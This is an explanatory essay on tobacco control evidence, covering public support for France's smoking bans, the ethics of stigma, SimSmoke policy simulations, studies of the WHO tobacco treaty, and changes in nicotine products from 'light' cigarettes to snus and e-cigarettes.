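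France went further than many smokers wanted when it banned smoking in most workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. Fong, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France’s Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, surveyed about 1,700 smokers and 500 non-smokers just before the first ban. They surveyed as many as they could again in 2008 and 2012, and replaced those who had dropped out.

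| Bars in France | Before the ban | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who supported a ban | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| Non-smokers who supported a ban | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| Smokers who saw people smoking inside on their last visit | 97% | 4% | 6% |

Before France banned smoking in bars, only about half of adults supported the ban, assuming that about a third of adults smoked. Within a year of the ban, smoking inside bars had almost disappeared. Nearly four in ten smokers still didn't support the law, so most of them must have obeyed it anyway. Smokers' support kept growing over the next four years, so much of their change in opinion came after they had changed their behaviour.

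The change also reached places the law did not cover. The share of smokers who kept their own homes smoke-free rose from 23% before the bans to 37% in 2012, as the tipping model would predict. There was no comparison group, and the government ran media campaigns before each ban, so some of the rise in support might have happened without a law. But smokers' support doubled in under two years, which is much faster than opinion usually changes.

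Bar workers in other countries became more favourable towards smoking bans too. In Ireland, about three-quarters of the 220 workers in *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* thought before the ban that it was needed to protect their health, and over 90% thought so afterwards. Scottish bar staff were also positive about the ban before it began and more so afterwards, according to *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*. But 55% of the bar managers approached for the Scottish study refused to take part, possibly in protest, so the staff surveyed may have been unusually supportive.

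Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *The Support for Smoke Free Policy* reports that smokers in Thailand were more worried about harming others, and more likely to support smoke-free policies, than smokers in Malaysia, where the laws were weaker. These attitudes could be a result of Thailand's stronger laws or part of what made it possible to pass them.

This evidence suggests that norms and laws changed in turn. Annoyance among non-smokers made mild restrictions possible in the 1970s, and evidence of harm then justified stricter ones. By the time of the French ban, a law that roughly half the public supported could gain the support of most of the rest. Norms clearly had to change somewhat before such a law, but not completely. Germany had weaker rules and more open defiance, which suggests that enforcement matters as well as timing.

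### Whether stigma is a fair price

Denormalization works partly through shame. Ronald Bayer and Jennifer Stuber (2006) pointed out that public-health officials had spent years fighting the stigma attached to AIDS, then accepted stigma as a useful tool against smoking. Smoking had meanwhile become concentrated among poorer people, so the shame fell mostly on those who already had low status. Bayer and Stuber left open the possibility that using stigma this way could be justified, but they wanted its supporters to show that the gain in health outweighed the harm.

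Some smokers do feel this shame. A 23-year-old man in *A qualitative exploration of young adult smokers’ responses to novel tobacco warnings* smoked only at home because he found being seen with a cigarette "kind of embarrassing". Shame may persuade smokers like him to quit, but it may also lead them to hide their smoking from a doctor who could help.

Disapproval also has less effect when a person's friends all smoke. *Addressing Smoking Cessation among Women in Substance Use Treatment* describes single mothers who felt stigmatized for smoking, at treatment centres where smoking was the main way to make friends. Some women who arrived as non-smokers started smoking there. Disapproval from outsiders did little to help the women, and a smoke-free centre might have helped more by changing what they did together.

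The usual reply to Bayer and Stuber is that poorer people also suffer most of the disease, so they have the most to gain if smoking becomes less acceptable. Children benefit especially, because they may never start. The comparison with AIDS is also imperfect, because a rule about where to smoke restricts an act that affects other people. French smokers' growing support for the bans suggests that many of them didn't feel attacked.

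This reply is convincing for smoke-free laws, which require smokers to step outside. It is much weaker for messages that present smokers themselves as dirty or disgusting, because such messages protect no one from smoke and add to the shame of people who have tried and failed to quit.

The case for smoke-free laws is also weaker outdoors, where smoke disperses quickly. According to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), the government began consulting on smoke-free rules for certain outdoor places in February 2026, and the act that became law in April lets it strengthen protections in some public places. The stated aim is particularly to protect children and medically vulnerable people. That is a good reason to ban smoking beside a hospital entrance, where patients can't easily avoid the smoke. On an open street the risk to bystanders is much smaller, so the case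 for a ban there would depend more on the claim that making smoking less visible leads fewer people to smoke.

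## Whole packages of measures and the WHO treaty

Most single measures seem to reduce smoking by a few percentage points at best, so the policy view depends on what they achieve together. This is hard to measure, because when a government raises taxes, bans advertising and enlarges warnings within a few years, it is almost impossible to tell which of them worked. Some researchers therefore simulate a population and combine the results of separate studies, while others compare countries that adopted different measures. Much of the evidence on whether the WHO's tobacco treaty, the FCTC, has made any difference also comes from comparing countries.

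### How a policy simulation works

The SimSmoke simulation has versions for more than 25 countries. In *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model*, Levy, de Almeida and Szklo (2012) used it to work out why smoking in Brazil had fallen by almost half since 1989.

The model starts with Brazil's population in 1989, divided by age, sex and smoking status (current, former or never). Each year some young people start smoking, some smokers quit, some former smokers relapse and some people die. The counterfactual assumes that policy never changes, so people of a given age and sex keep starting and quitting at the same rates. Even then, quitting slowly lowers prevalence, from 35.4% of adults in 1989 to 31.0% in 2010.

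The researchers then add the measures Brazil actually took. Each measure cuts prevalence by a set percentage, called its effect size, in the year it begins. In later years it also leads fewer people to start smoking and more to quit, so its effect grows. A complete ban on smoking at work, for example, has an effect size of 9%, and large pictorial warnings have one of 4%. A 10% price rise cuts smoking by 6% among people aged 15 to 17 but by only 1% among those aged 35 or over.

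In Brazil, cigarettes cost 2.3 times as much in 2010 as in 1989 after adjusting for inflation, mostly because of taxes. The government also restricted advertising, required pictorial warnings on the back of packs and limited smoking in public places. A model that includes all these measures estimates smoking prevalence in 2010 at 16.8%. On these figures, policy caused 14.2 percentage points of an 18.6-point fall, or about three-quarters.

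Levy and colleagues also ran the model with one measure at a time. The last column shows the share of smokers who would remain under each measure.

| Measure | Reduction in 2010 prevalence | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 27.1% | 0.729 |
| Advertising restrictions | 7.7% | 0.923 |
| Smoke-free laws | 7.6% | 0.924 |
| Help with quitting | 5.5% | 0.945 |
| Health warnings | 4.4% | 0.956 |
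| Media campaigns | 3.5% | 0.965 |
| Limits on sales to young people | 0.2% | 0.998 |
| All together | 45.9% | 0.541 |

The separate reductions add up to 56%, but together the measures cut smoking by only 46%, because each one acts on the smokers that the others leave behind. To combine them, we multiply the shares that remain:

0.729 × 0.923 × 0.924 × 0.945 × 0.956 × 0.965 × 0.998 = 0.541

Multiplying the counterfactual of 31.0% by 0.541 gives 16.8%. Higher prices account for 48% of the effect (27.1% divided by the 56% total).

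The model assumes that the shares can be multiplied. The combined effect should be smaller than this gives if taxes and smoke-free laws mostly lead the same lightly addicted smokers to quit, and larger if each measure strengthens the others by making smoking less normal. The model includes such reinforcement only between media campaigns and other measures, where it adds very little.

### The American results and the deaths avoided

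Levy, Yuan and Li (2018), in *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, did the same for the United States from 1993 to 2017. They counted people who smoked cigarettes but did not also use smokeless tobacco. In the model, 13.6% of men smoked in 2017, compared with 20.9% if policies had stayed as they were in 1993. For women, the figures are 11.9% and 18.4%. Policy therefore made smoking about 35% lower than it would otherwise have been, which explains a little over 60% of the fall since 1993.

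Prices account for 71% of this effect, smoke-free laws for 11% and help with quitting for 10%. But the model uses the prices smokers paid, which include manufacturers' own increases, so some of the 71% did not come from taxes.

States with weaker tobacco policies should have benefited less from them. Kentucky has low cigarette taxes, and its local smoke-free laws cover only about a third of its people. In *The Kentucky SimSmoke Tobacco Control Policy Model*, Sánchez-Romero, Yuan and colleagues (2020) estimated that policies since 1993 had cut smoking there by 23 to 24%. In 2017, 24.6% of adults in Kentucky smoked, compared with 14.0% nationally, though attitudes in a tobacco-growing state may explain part of that gap.

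The model estimates deaths by multiplying the number of current and former smokers at each age by their extra risk of dying. American policies since 1993 had prevented about 436,000 deaths by 2017, and the model projects 7.5 million by 2067. Nearly all of the benefit comes later because someone kept from starting at 18 would probably not have died of smoking until middle or old age.

The 2014 study led by Theodore Holford estimates that tobacco control has prevented about eight million premature deaths since 1964. This is compatible with the much smaller SimSmoke figure for 2017, because Holford's study starts three decades earlier and so includes people who quit in the 1960s and 1970s and would otherwise have died by now. It also estimates the effect of the whole campaign, including publicity, while SimSmoke covers only changes in specific measures. David Levy was a senior figure in both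 studies, so they are not fully independent.

*Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (Van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012) used a different model to estimate that lower smoking since 1960 had added 1.2 years to men's life expectancy by 2004 and 0.6 years to women's. If people kept starting and quitting at 2004 rates, men would eventually gain another 1.3 years and women another 0.9. In the paper's counterfactual, 80% of men and 55% of women take up smoking, as in the 1940s and 1950s, and smokers quit at half the 2004 rate. The estimated benefit of tobacco control therefore includes the effect of every change since then, even any that would have come from people simply learning about the danger.

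Estimates of deaths prevented also depend on how dangerous smoking is in each country. For Brazil, Levy and colleagues assumed that smokers die at about 2.1 times the rate of people who never smoked, as in the United States. With that ratio, they estimated that policies since 1989 would prevent almost seven million deaths by 2050. Studies in Taiwan and Korea found a ratio nearer 1.6, and using it would reduce the estimate to about 4.5 million.

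### What the models cannot test

The main weakness of these simulations is that the researchers supplied the effect sizes themselves. If Levy and colleagues had assumed that warnings have no effect, their model would have shown none. They took the effect sizes from earlier studies, mostly in rich countries, and from expert advice. When they varied the effect sizes within a range they considered plausible, the combined reduction in Brazil ran from 28% to 66%.

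The price effect shows how much this matters. In the model, raising prices to 2.3 times their starting level cuts prevalence by 27%, which implies a price elasticity of prevalence of nearly -0.4, about twice the Tobacconomics estimate for adults. At an elasticity of -0.2, the same price rise would cut prevalence by only 15%, and prevalence in the model would end at 19.5% instead of 16.8%. The higher elasticity may be right, since it includes the effect of fewer young people starting to smoke over two decades, but we can't confirm that from the model.

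The main evidence for the model is that it matches what happened. It predicted that smoking among Brazilian men would fall by 48% between 1989 and 2008, and surveys showed a fall of 47%. For women the two figures were almost identical. But some errors for particular age groups cancelled out in these overall figures. Among women aged 45 to 64, the model predicted a fall of 42% and the surveys showed 24%. Among men aged 18 to 24, it predicted 42% and the surveys showed 57%. The researchers had also filled gaps in the Brazilian data with Dutch figures, partly because these fitted better than American ones, so the match is not an entirely independent test.

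Even a perfect match would not show that the counterfactual was right. Suppose that, without any new policy, growing worry about smoking among Brazilians would have reduced prevalence to 25% by 2010 instead of 31%. Policy would then have had to cut smoking by only 33% to reach 16.8%, and the model would fit the surveys just as well.

The American version's predictions for young adults were inaccurate. Levy and colleagues predicted that smoking among men aged 18 to 24 would fall by 19% between 1993 and 2002, but it rose by 5%. From 2011 to 2015, adult smoking fell faster than predicted, and they thought e-cigarettes might be the reason. The model doesn't include e-cigarettes or the influence of one person's quitting on another's.

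### Estimating the effects from many countries

Researchers can estimate effect sizes, instead of assuming them, by comparing countries that changed their policies by different amounts. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) did this for 175 countries from 2009 to 2017, using WHO scores that run from 2 for the weakest policy to 5 for the strongest. A one-point improvement in smoke-free laws was associated with about 1% lower smoking prevalence, and a one-point improvement in either warnings or advertising bans with about 2%. Smoking was also lower where cigarettes cost more relative to income.

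Flor and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 30 million (3%) more smokers in 2017 if policies in 155 of these countries had stayed at their 2008 levels. Between 2009 and 2017, worldwide smoking prevalence fell from 36.3% to 33.5% among men and from 7.9% to 6.7% among women. Stronger policies therefore explain roughly a third of the fall among men and a little over a quarter among women.

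That is far below the three-quarters modelled for Brazil, partly because most governments did less than Brazil and had less time for the effects to build up. But Flor and colleagues also estimated that if every country had adopted the strictest warnings, advertising bans and smoke-free laws in 2009, together with high cigarette prices, there would have been about 100 million fewer smokers by 2017, a reduction of only 11%. On this evidence, even a very strong package takes much longer than eight years to halve smoking.

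As with many of the single-measure studies, the decline attributed to laws in these estimates may already have been under way. The smoking figures are also partly modelled, since many countries don't run a survey every year.

### What the treaty requires

Governments began negotiating the FCTC in 1999 and adopted it in May 2003. More than 180 countries have ratified it. The United States signed but never ratified it.

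The treaty is much firmer on some measures than on others. It gives countries three years to put health warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of the pack, and five years to ban all tobacco advertising, as far as their constitutions allow. They must also protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and other indoor public places. They have to act against smuggling and sales to children, and keep the tobacco industry from influencing health policy. Taxes had the largest effect in the simulations, but the article on them is one of the treaty's weakest. It recommends only that governments take their health goals into account, and sets no minimum rate. The treaty has no penalty for a country that ignores it.

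In 2008 the WHO turned the treaty's main obligations into a list called MPOWER, which stands for monitoring tobacco use, protecting people from smoke, offering help to quit, warning about the dangers, enforcing advertising bans and raising taxes. The WHO scores each country on each item. In *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017) counted how many of 126 countries had reached the highest level on five of the measures.

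| Measure | Highest level | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | At least 75% of the price of the most popular brands | 3 | 28 |
| Smoke-free places | All public places, including offices, bars and public transport | 7 | 35 |
| Warnings | Pictures and text covering on average half of the front and back of the pack | 7 | 32 |
| Advertising | Ban on all direct and indirect advertising, promotion and sponsorship | 4 | 16 |
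| Help with quitting | Free national quitline, with nicotine replacement and some other treatment at least partly paid for | 10 | 20 |

Only one country had reached the highest level on all five measures by 2014, and 51 had not reached it on any. Progress has continued since then, especially on warnings. The WHO's 2025 report on the tobacco epidemic counted 110 countries with large pictorial warnings, but only four with the full package: Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Turkey.

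### Whether the treaty reduced smoking

The treaty can reduce smoking if it leads governments to pass laws they would not otherwise have passed, and those laws work. There is some evidence that it led to laws. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) found that countries that had ratified earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings by 2018 or 2019, after allowing for income and for what each country had already done. But governments that ratified quickly may have been more concerned about smoking to begin with, and might have passed these laws without the treaty.

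To test whether the laws work, Gravely and colleagues compared how many measures each country had raised to the highest level between 2007 and 2014 with how much its smoking prevalence changed between 2005 and 2015. After allowing for region, income and treaty membership, each extra measure was associated with a fall of 0.94 percentage points. Measured as a percentage of each country's initial smoking rate, the fall was about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

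The average country added about 0.8 of a measure, and its smoking prevalence fell by 2.55 percentage points. If each measure lowered prevalence by 0.94 points, the new measures would explain about 30% of that fall, close to the share implied by Flor and colleagues. This count excludes improvements that fell short of the highest level, so policy as a whole may explain more. But the new measures can't have caused any fall between 2005 and 2007, because they came later. The study also can't show that the treaty led countries to adopt the measures, because they could have done so without it.

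Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, looked for an effect of the treaty itself. They collected data on cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries where over 95% of the world's cigarettes are smoked. They used production, trade and sales records because modelled estimates smooth out the sudden changes that a before-and-after test needs to detect.

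They tested whether the yearly change in consumption shifted after 2003. They also predicted consumption after 2003 from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. They did not find with either method that the global decline had sped up. The result was the same when they measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding on each country.

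This is weaker evidence against the treaty than it sounds. By 2008, consumption was about 150 cigarettes per adult higher than predicted. Only a difference of more than 364, almost a third of what the average American adult smoked in 2012, would have fallen outside the model's normal margin of error. The test could therefore have missed a fairly large effect. Counting cigarettes worldwide also gives a lot of weight to China, although Hoffman and colleagues got a similar result when they excluded it.

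Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, argued that cigarettes per adult was the wrong measure. A treaty that discourages teenagers from starting would hardly affect total consumption at first, because established smokers smoke most of the cigarettes. They also objected to using 2003 as the main starting date, because only five countries ratified the treaty that year, and to using trends going back to 1970.

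They instead studied smoking among people aged 10 to 24, and quitting among those aged 45 to 59, in 170 countries. They left out China, where state-owned companies sell most of the cigarettes and youth smoking rose after ratification. For each country they compared the ten years before ratification with the ten years after. Ten years after ratification, the share of young people who smoked was 7.5% lower than the earlier trend predicted. They estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers, with a range from 0.4 million to nearly 48 million, and that 2 million more people had quit.

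Young people's smoking fell about three times as much in the 23 countries that also raised taxes substantially as in the rest. This fits the idea that ratifying the treaty does little unless a government also passes strong measures, though governments that raise taxes may well be taking other steps to reduce smoking too.

The two studies disagree most about rich and poor countries. Hoffman and colleagues found that by 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more. They suggested that rising incomes had made cigarettes easier to afford, and that companies facing strict rules in rich countries had moved their marketing elsewhere. Paraje and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the largest gains among young people in the poorest countries and smoking declining more slowly than expected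 in rich ones.

Both could be partly right, because adult smokers in a growing economy might smoke more while fewer teenagers start. But neither pattern looks very reliable. When Hoffman and colleagues looked only at trends, they found no significant change in rich countries. In the poorest countries, youth smoking was about 8.7% before ratification, 8.6% in the year of ratification and 8.2% afterwards, yet Paraje and colleagues put it 37% below their projection after ten years. They must have projected a steep rise in youth smoking without the treaty, although it had been almost flat. They had fitted a curved trend to the earlier years, and extending a curve a decade beyond its data can easily produce this kind of error.

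A better test would compare countries that ratified with similar ones that did not, but almost every country ratified within a few years. Only ten of the 126 countries that Gravely and colleagues studied were non-members, and those ten, which included Cuba, Indonesia, Switzerland and the United States, had little else in common. Smoking in the United States fell below 10% without ratification, so a country can cut smoking without joining the treaty. But the United States had been campaigning against smoking for four decades when the treaty took effect, and it probably had much less to gain than a country that was just starting.

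## How the product changed in response

Cigarette companies kept changing their product, though most studies of taxes, warnings and smoking bans treat it as unchanged. From the 1950s the companies sold filtered and "light" cigarettes that seemed safer but mostly weren't. Since the late 1970s, drug companies, inventors and eventually the cigarette companies have also sold nicotine without smoke, which is probably much safer than smoking. These newer products may account for some of the recent decline in smoking.

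### Filters

Filters became popular during the first lung cancer scare. They were on only 1.4% of cigarettes sold in the US in 1952, but on over 40% by the end of the decade (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, *Illusion of filtration*, 2023). Early filter brands made open health claims. Kent promoted its "Micronite" filter as protection for smokers, though the filter contained asbestos until 1956.

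Health officials were also very hopeful about less harmful cigarettes. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that smoke with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*. That view was reasonable at the time. Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found somewhat less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar brands.

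Smokers of filtered brands may have been slightly better off because they burned less tobacco, rather than because of the filter. Cummings and colleagues used Philip Morris's records to compare nine popular brands from 1960 to 1990 and found that filtered cigarettes always contained less tobacco than unfiltered ones. In 1960, a filtered Marlboro held 0.88 grams, compared with 1 gram in an unfiltered Lucky Strike.

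### "Light" cigarettes and the smoking machine

From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission published tar and nicotine figures for each brand, measured by a machine that took a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Manufacturers could lower the figures by making tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke.

But smokers don't puff like the machine. If air from the holes makes up half of each puff, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contains 17.5 millilitres of smoke. Now suppose a smoker takes a 55-millilitre puff and covers some of the holes, so that air makes up only a quarter of it. The smoker gets about 41 millilitres of smoke, more than twice what the machine gets from the same cigarette.

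Smokers drew harder on low-tar cigarettes to get their usual dose of nicotine. They also took more puffs or smoked more cigarettes, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Low-Tar Cigarettes*, which describes a 2001 review of the evidence. David Burns, the review's senior scientific editor, told CancerNetwork that the ventilation holes in the filters were exactly where smokers would block them with their lips or fingers.

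The companies knew that smokers compensated. In 1961 Philip Morris's head of research wrote that a smoker who switched to a high-filtration cigarette often "winds up smoking more units in order to provide himself with the same delivery".

Ventilation was only one way to lower the readings. Marlboro's tar reading fell from 27 milligrams in 1960 to 17 in 1975, before the brand had any ventilation, partly because each cigarette contained less tobacco. Its nicotine reading fell by a smaller percentage.

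The people most worried about smoking, or most interested in quitting, tended to choose "light" brands. The National Cancer Institute found no evidence that switching helped them quit, and thought the marketing might have delayed real attempts. If so, publicity about the dangers of smoking led some worried smokers to switch cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit.

### What happened to smokers' lung cancer risk

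The average tar reading of American cigarettes fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1950s and the 1990s. If the readings had reflected what smokers inhaled, smokers' risk of lung cancer should have fallen too. Two large American Cancer Society studies and five later studies let researchers check this among people aged 55 and over.

| Lung cancer | 1959–65 | 1982–88 | 2000–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
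| Deaths per 100,000 a year, men who smoked | 305 | 707 | 799 |
| Deaths per 100,000 a year, men who never smoked | 27 | 35 | 34 |
| Deaths per 100,000 a year, women who smoked | 30 | 292 | 506 |
| Deaths per 100,000 a year, women who never smoked | 18 | 28 | 22 |
| Smokers' risk relative to never-smokers, men | 12.2 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Smokers' risk relative to never-smokers, women | 2.7 | 12.7 | 25.7 |

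Much of the increase among women reflects longer smoking histories. Few older women in the early 1960s had smoked heavily since their teens, but many had by 2000. But changes in smoking habits do not seem to explain all of the increase in risk. The National Cancer Institute notes that risk rose between the first two periods even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes people smoked and for how many years.

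Some researchers think ventilated filters made cigarettes more harmful. In 2014 the Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design had increased adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer that often starts deep in the lung. In *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2017), Song, Benowitz and colleagues argue that ventilation contributed by changing how the tobacco burned and letting smokers inhale more smoke. But tests generally show that ventilated cigarettes don't reduce smokers' exposure, not that they increase it, so their argument depends on smoke reaching different parts of the lung.

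Researchers also dispute whether smoking has become deadlier overall. In US surveys, the gap between smokers' and never-smokers' chances of dying within five years grew from 3.4 percentage points in 1987–90 to 4.9 in 2012–13. Lawton, Dowd and colleagues (2026), in *Why the mortality penalty of smoking is rising over time*, found that the gap at any given age had hardly changed. The overall gap grew because smokers were older on average, and the gap is larger at older ages. Their study covers deaths from all causes since 1987, so it can't settle what happened to lung cancer risk before then. But even a stable risk would mean that decades of redesigning cigarettes had not made smoking safer.

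US law has banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packs since 2010. Manufacturers kept selling the same cigarettes under new names, often based on the colour of the pack, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

### Nicotine as a medicine

Nicotine gum came from Leo, a Swedish drug company. In 1967 Claes Lundgren, a physiologist at Lund University, told Leo's research director, Ove Fernö, that submarine crews used chewing tobacco when they couldn't smoke. Fernö's team developed a gum that released nicotine slowly, which Switzerland approved in 1978 and the US in 1984. Patches followed in the early 1990s.

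Nicotine replacement products, such as gum and patches, relieve craving but do not deliver nicotine in the rapid peaks that a cigarette does, which makes them less addictive but also less satisfying. In trials they raise the chance of quitting for at least six months by about half, but few people quit without them, so the chance remains low.

The effect of nicotine products such as the patch on national smoking rates has been hard to find. Pierce and Gilpin (2002) found that once these products went on general sale, Californian smokers who used them were no longer more successful at quitting long term than those who didn't. Perhaps people who buy a patch without any other help use it less carefully than people in a trial, or perhaps more addicted smokers are more likely to buy one. In their simulation of American smoking, Levy and colleagues assumed that making medicines available would cut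 smoking by only 1% at first and increase quitting by 6%.

### Snus in Sweden and Norway

Snus is moist tobacco that people place under the upper lip. Swedes used it long before cigarettes became common, and in the 1970s the state tobacco company started selling it in small, tidier pouches. The European Union bans its sale in every member state except Sweden.

Daily smoking in Sweden fell from 16% in 2003 to 4.8% in 2025, below the 5% that the country counts as "smoke-free", according to PhilSTAR Life. About a quarter of the population still used nicotine every day in some form. CAN's *Self-reported smoking and snus use habits 2003–2025* (2026), the survey report behind the smoking figures, adds that another 5% smoke occasionally, for a total of about 10%, roughly the same as in Britain and the US. The surveys may miss a lot of smoking, because people report only about half of the cigarettes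 sold in Sweden, according to Cancerfonden's *Swedish Tobacco Policy*.

Snus probably kept many Swedish men from smoking, but it can't easily explain the whole decline. Daily snus use stayed around 11–13% until 2021, according to *Swedish tobacco policy*, while smoking kept falling. Daily smoking has fallen most among women, who traditionally used much less snus than men. Sweden also had advertising restrictions, smoke-free laws and free help with quitting.

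Norway's evidence is clearer because its surveys count people who use either product. The table combines daily and occasional use, with figures from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Tobacco use among adults (Indicator 10)*.

| Norway | Smoke | Use snus | Use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 2006–10 | 32% | 18% | 39% |
| Men, 2021–25 | 17% | 26% | 37% |
| Women, 2006–10 | 31% | 4% | 32% |
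| Women, 2021–25 | 14% | 13% | 24% |

In Norway, smoking fell by about half among both men and women. But the share of men using cigarettes or snus hardly changed, while among women it fell by a quarter. Men largely replaced cigarettes with snus, and women partly gave up tobacco.

Nicotine pouches are a newer version of snus with no tobacco leaf. Swedish Match, the successor to the old state company, launched its Zyn pouches in the US in 2014. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the US, bought Swedish Match in 2022. There are few long-term studies of pouches, and it is too early to say how much pouches have reduced smoking.

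### Heated tobacco in Japan

Philip Morris International began selling IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, in Nagoya, Japan, in 2014 and nationwide in 2016. Japan effectively bans ordinary sales of e-cigarettes containing nicotine, so IQOS had little competition from them.

Cigarette sales in Japan then roughly halved, from about 183 billion in 2015 to 94 billion in 2021. Stoklosa and colleagues (2020) used the staggered launch of IQOS as a natural experiment. In each of the 11 regions they studied, cigarette sales began to fall sharply when IQOS arrived. A national tax or health campaign would have affected all the regions at once, so heated tobacco very probably caused much of the fall.

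Far fewer people gave up tobacco altogether. The share of Japanese adults who smoked or used heated tobacco fell from about 18% in 2015 to 16% in 2023. Heated tobacco produces lower levels of many harmful chemicals than cigarettes, but it is too new for anyone to know how much disease it causes. Many of its users continue to smoke, which reduces any benefit.

### E-cigarettes in New Zealand and Britain

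Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist, developed the modern e-cigarette in 2003. It heats a nicotine liquid into a vapour and contains no tobacco leaf. Small companies built most of the early market, and in the 2010s cigarette companies started buying them or launching their own brands.

Daily smoking in New Zealand fell from about 16% in 2011–12 to 12% in 2019–20, then to about 7% in 2023–24. Over the second period, daily vaping rose from 3.5% to 11%. Large annual tobacco tax increases ended in 2020, so they can't easily explain why smoking then fell faster. In Australia, which restricted e-cigarettes much more, smoking fell only about half as much over a similar period. This is fairly good evidence that vaping helped. But New Zealand's smoking rate barely changed after 2022–23, though vaping was still increasing, so the effect may be weakening.

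In Great Britain, 9.9% of people aged 16 and over used e-cigarettes in 2025 and 8.7% smoked, according to the Office for National Statistics. Vapers first outnumbered smokers in 2024. The share who vaped rose from 6.4% in 2020 but was flat between 2024 and 2025.

Beard and colleagues (2020) estimated that e-cigarettes led to between 50,700 and 69,930 extra successful quits in England in 2017, or about 0.12 to 0.16% of adults. Smoking in the UK fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year from 2011 to 2025, so on these figures, quitting with e-cigarettes explains roughly a fifth of the decline. The estimate leaves out young people who vaped and never started smoking, so the full effect could be larger.

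### Whether e-cigarettes help people quit

The best evidence that e-cigarettes can help smokers quit comes from randomized trials. Cochrane's review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026, included 80 studies of 29,861 adults, though not all the studies were randomized. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 might stop smoking for at least six months, compared with about 6 of every 100 who use patches, gum or similar products, and 5 of every 100 who have counselling alone or no support.

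Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes work better than other nicotine products. It is less confident about how they compare with counselling or no help, because people in those trials knew which treatment they were getting. The British epidemiologist John Britton told the Science Media Centre (2026) that stop-smoking services should promote vaping as an option.

The advantage is worth having, but most people who try to quit with an e-cigarette still fail. If a million smokers used e-cigarettes instead of patches or gum, perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 more would quit. Many would also keep vaping. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), a summary of the previous edition, reports that 54% of people who used e-cigarettes to quit were still using them at six months.

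People who switched completely from smoking to vaping had much less carbon monoxide in their bodies than those who kept smoking, including those who did both. "Light" cigarettes, by contrast, mainly improved results on a machine test. But the vaping trials are too short to measure effects on cancer or lung disease. The well-known claim that vaping is 95% less harmful than smoking, from a 2015 Public Health England report, relied heavily on expert judgement.

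### Young people: a route into smoking or a replacement for it

The WHO estimates that at least 15 million people aged 13 to 15 vape. UN News reports that adolescents are on average nine times as likely to vape as adults in the same country. The WHO fears that this could reverse much of the progress against smoking.

The main evidence that vaping leads to smoking comes from studies that follow teenagers over time. A meta-analysis by Soneji and colleagues (2017) found that teenagers who had tried e-cigarettes had about 3.6 times the odds of later trying cigarettes as those who hadn't, after adjusting for other risk factors. But teenagers who try one risky thing are more likely to try another. Researchers can adjust for whether a teenager's friends or parents smoke, but they can't measure every difference in curiosity or rebelliousness.

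Levy and colleagues (2019) found that smoking among American teenagers and young adults fell faster after vaping became common around 2014. By 2024, about 15% of Americans aged 18 to 24 vaped and only 3.4% smoked, in Agaku's figures. If vaping usually led to smoking, youth smoking should have risen as vaping spread. Some teenagers may still go from vaping to smoking, but too few to outweigh everything else that was reducing smoking.

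This doesn't prove that vaping replaced smoking either. Between 2019 and 2024, vaping among American high-school students fell from 27.5% to 7.8%, and smoking fell from 5.8% to 1.7%. If vaping had been the main thing keeping these teenagers from smoking, smoking should have risen when so many of them stopped vaping.

Estimates of vaping's effect on teenage smoking can depend heavily on a projection. In New Zealand, Egger and colleagues (2025) found that smoking among 14- and 15-year-olds fell more slowly after 2010, when they say vaping emerged. About 3% smoked regularly in 2023, compared with a projected 1.8% if the earlier trend had continued. But few teenagers vaped in 2010, and a very steep decline is likely to slow eventually, even without vaping.

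Laws restricting e-cigarettes should provide a better test, but studies of them conflict. Friedman (2015) found that state bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors increased smaller-scale smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds by 0.9 percentage points. Abouk and Adams (2017) found that similar bans reduced smoking among high-school students. Abouk and colleagues (2023) found that taxes on e-cigarettes reduced youth vaping but increased youth smoking. The evidence that vaping replaces some smoking seems stronger than the evidence for a large gateway effect, but replacement doesn't explain most of the fall in youth smoking.

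### Whether a switch to safer nicotine is a success

Counter-adaptation means reducing the harm of a product that exploits people's drives, so a switch to safer nicotine counts as a success. Smoke causes most of the disease, and someone who gets nicotine without it avoids most of the danger. They may still depend on nicotine, but many people depend on coffee, and few consider that a public-health failure. Levy and colleagues put the death rate of Americans who use only smokeless tobacco at 1.15 times that of people who use no tobacco. Estimates for American smokers range from about 2.1 to 2.8 times. Smokeless tobacco therefore carries roughly a twelfth to a seventh of the extra risk of smoking.

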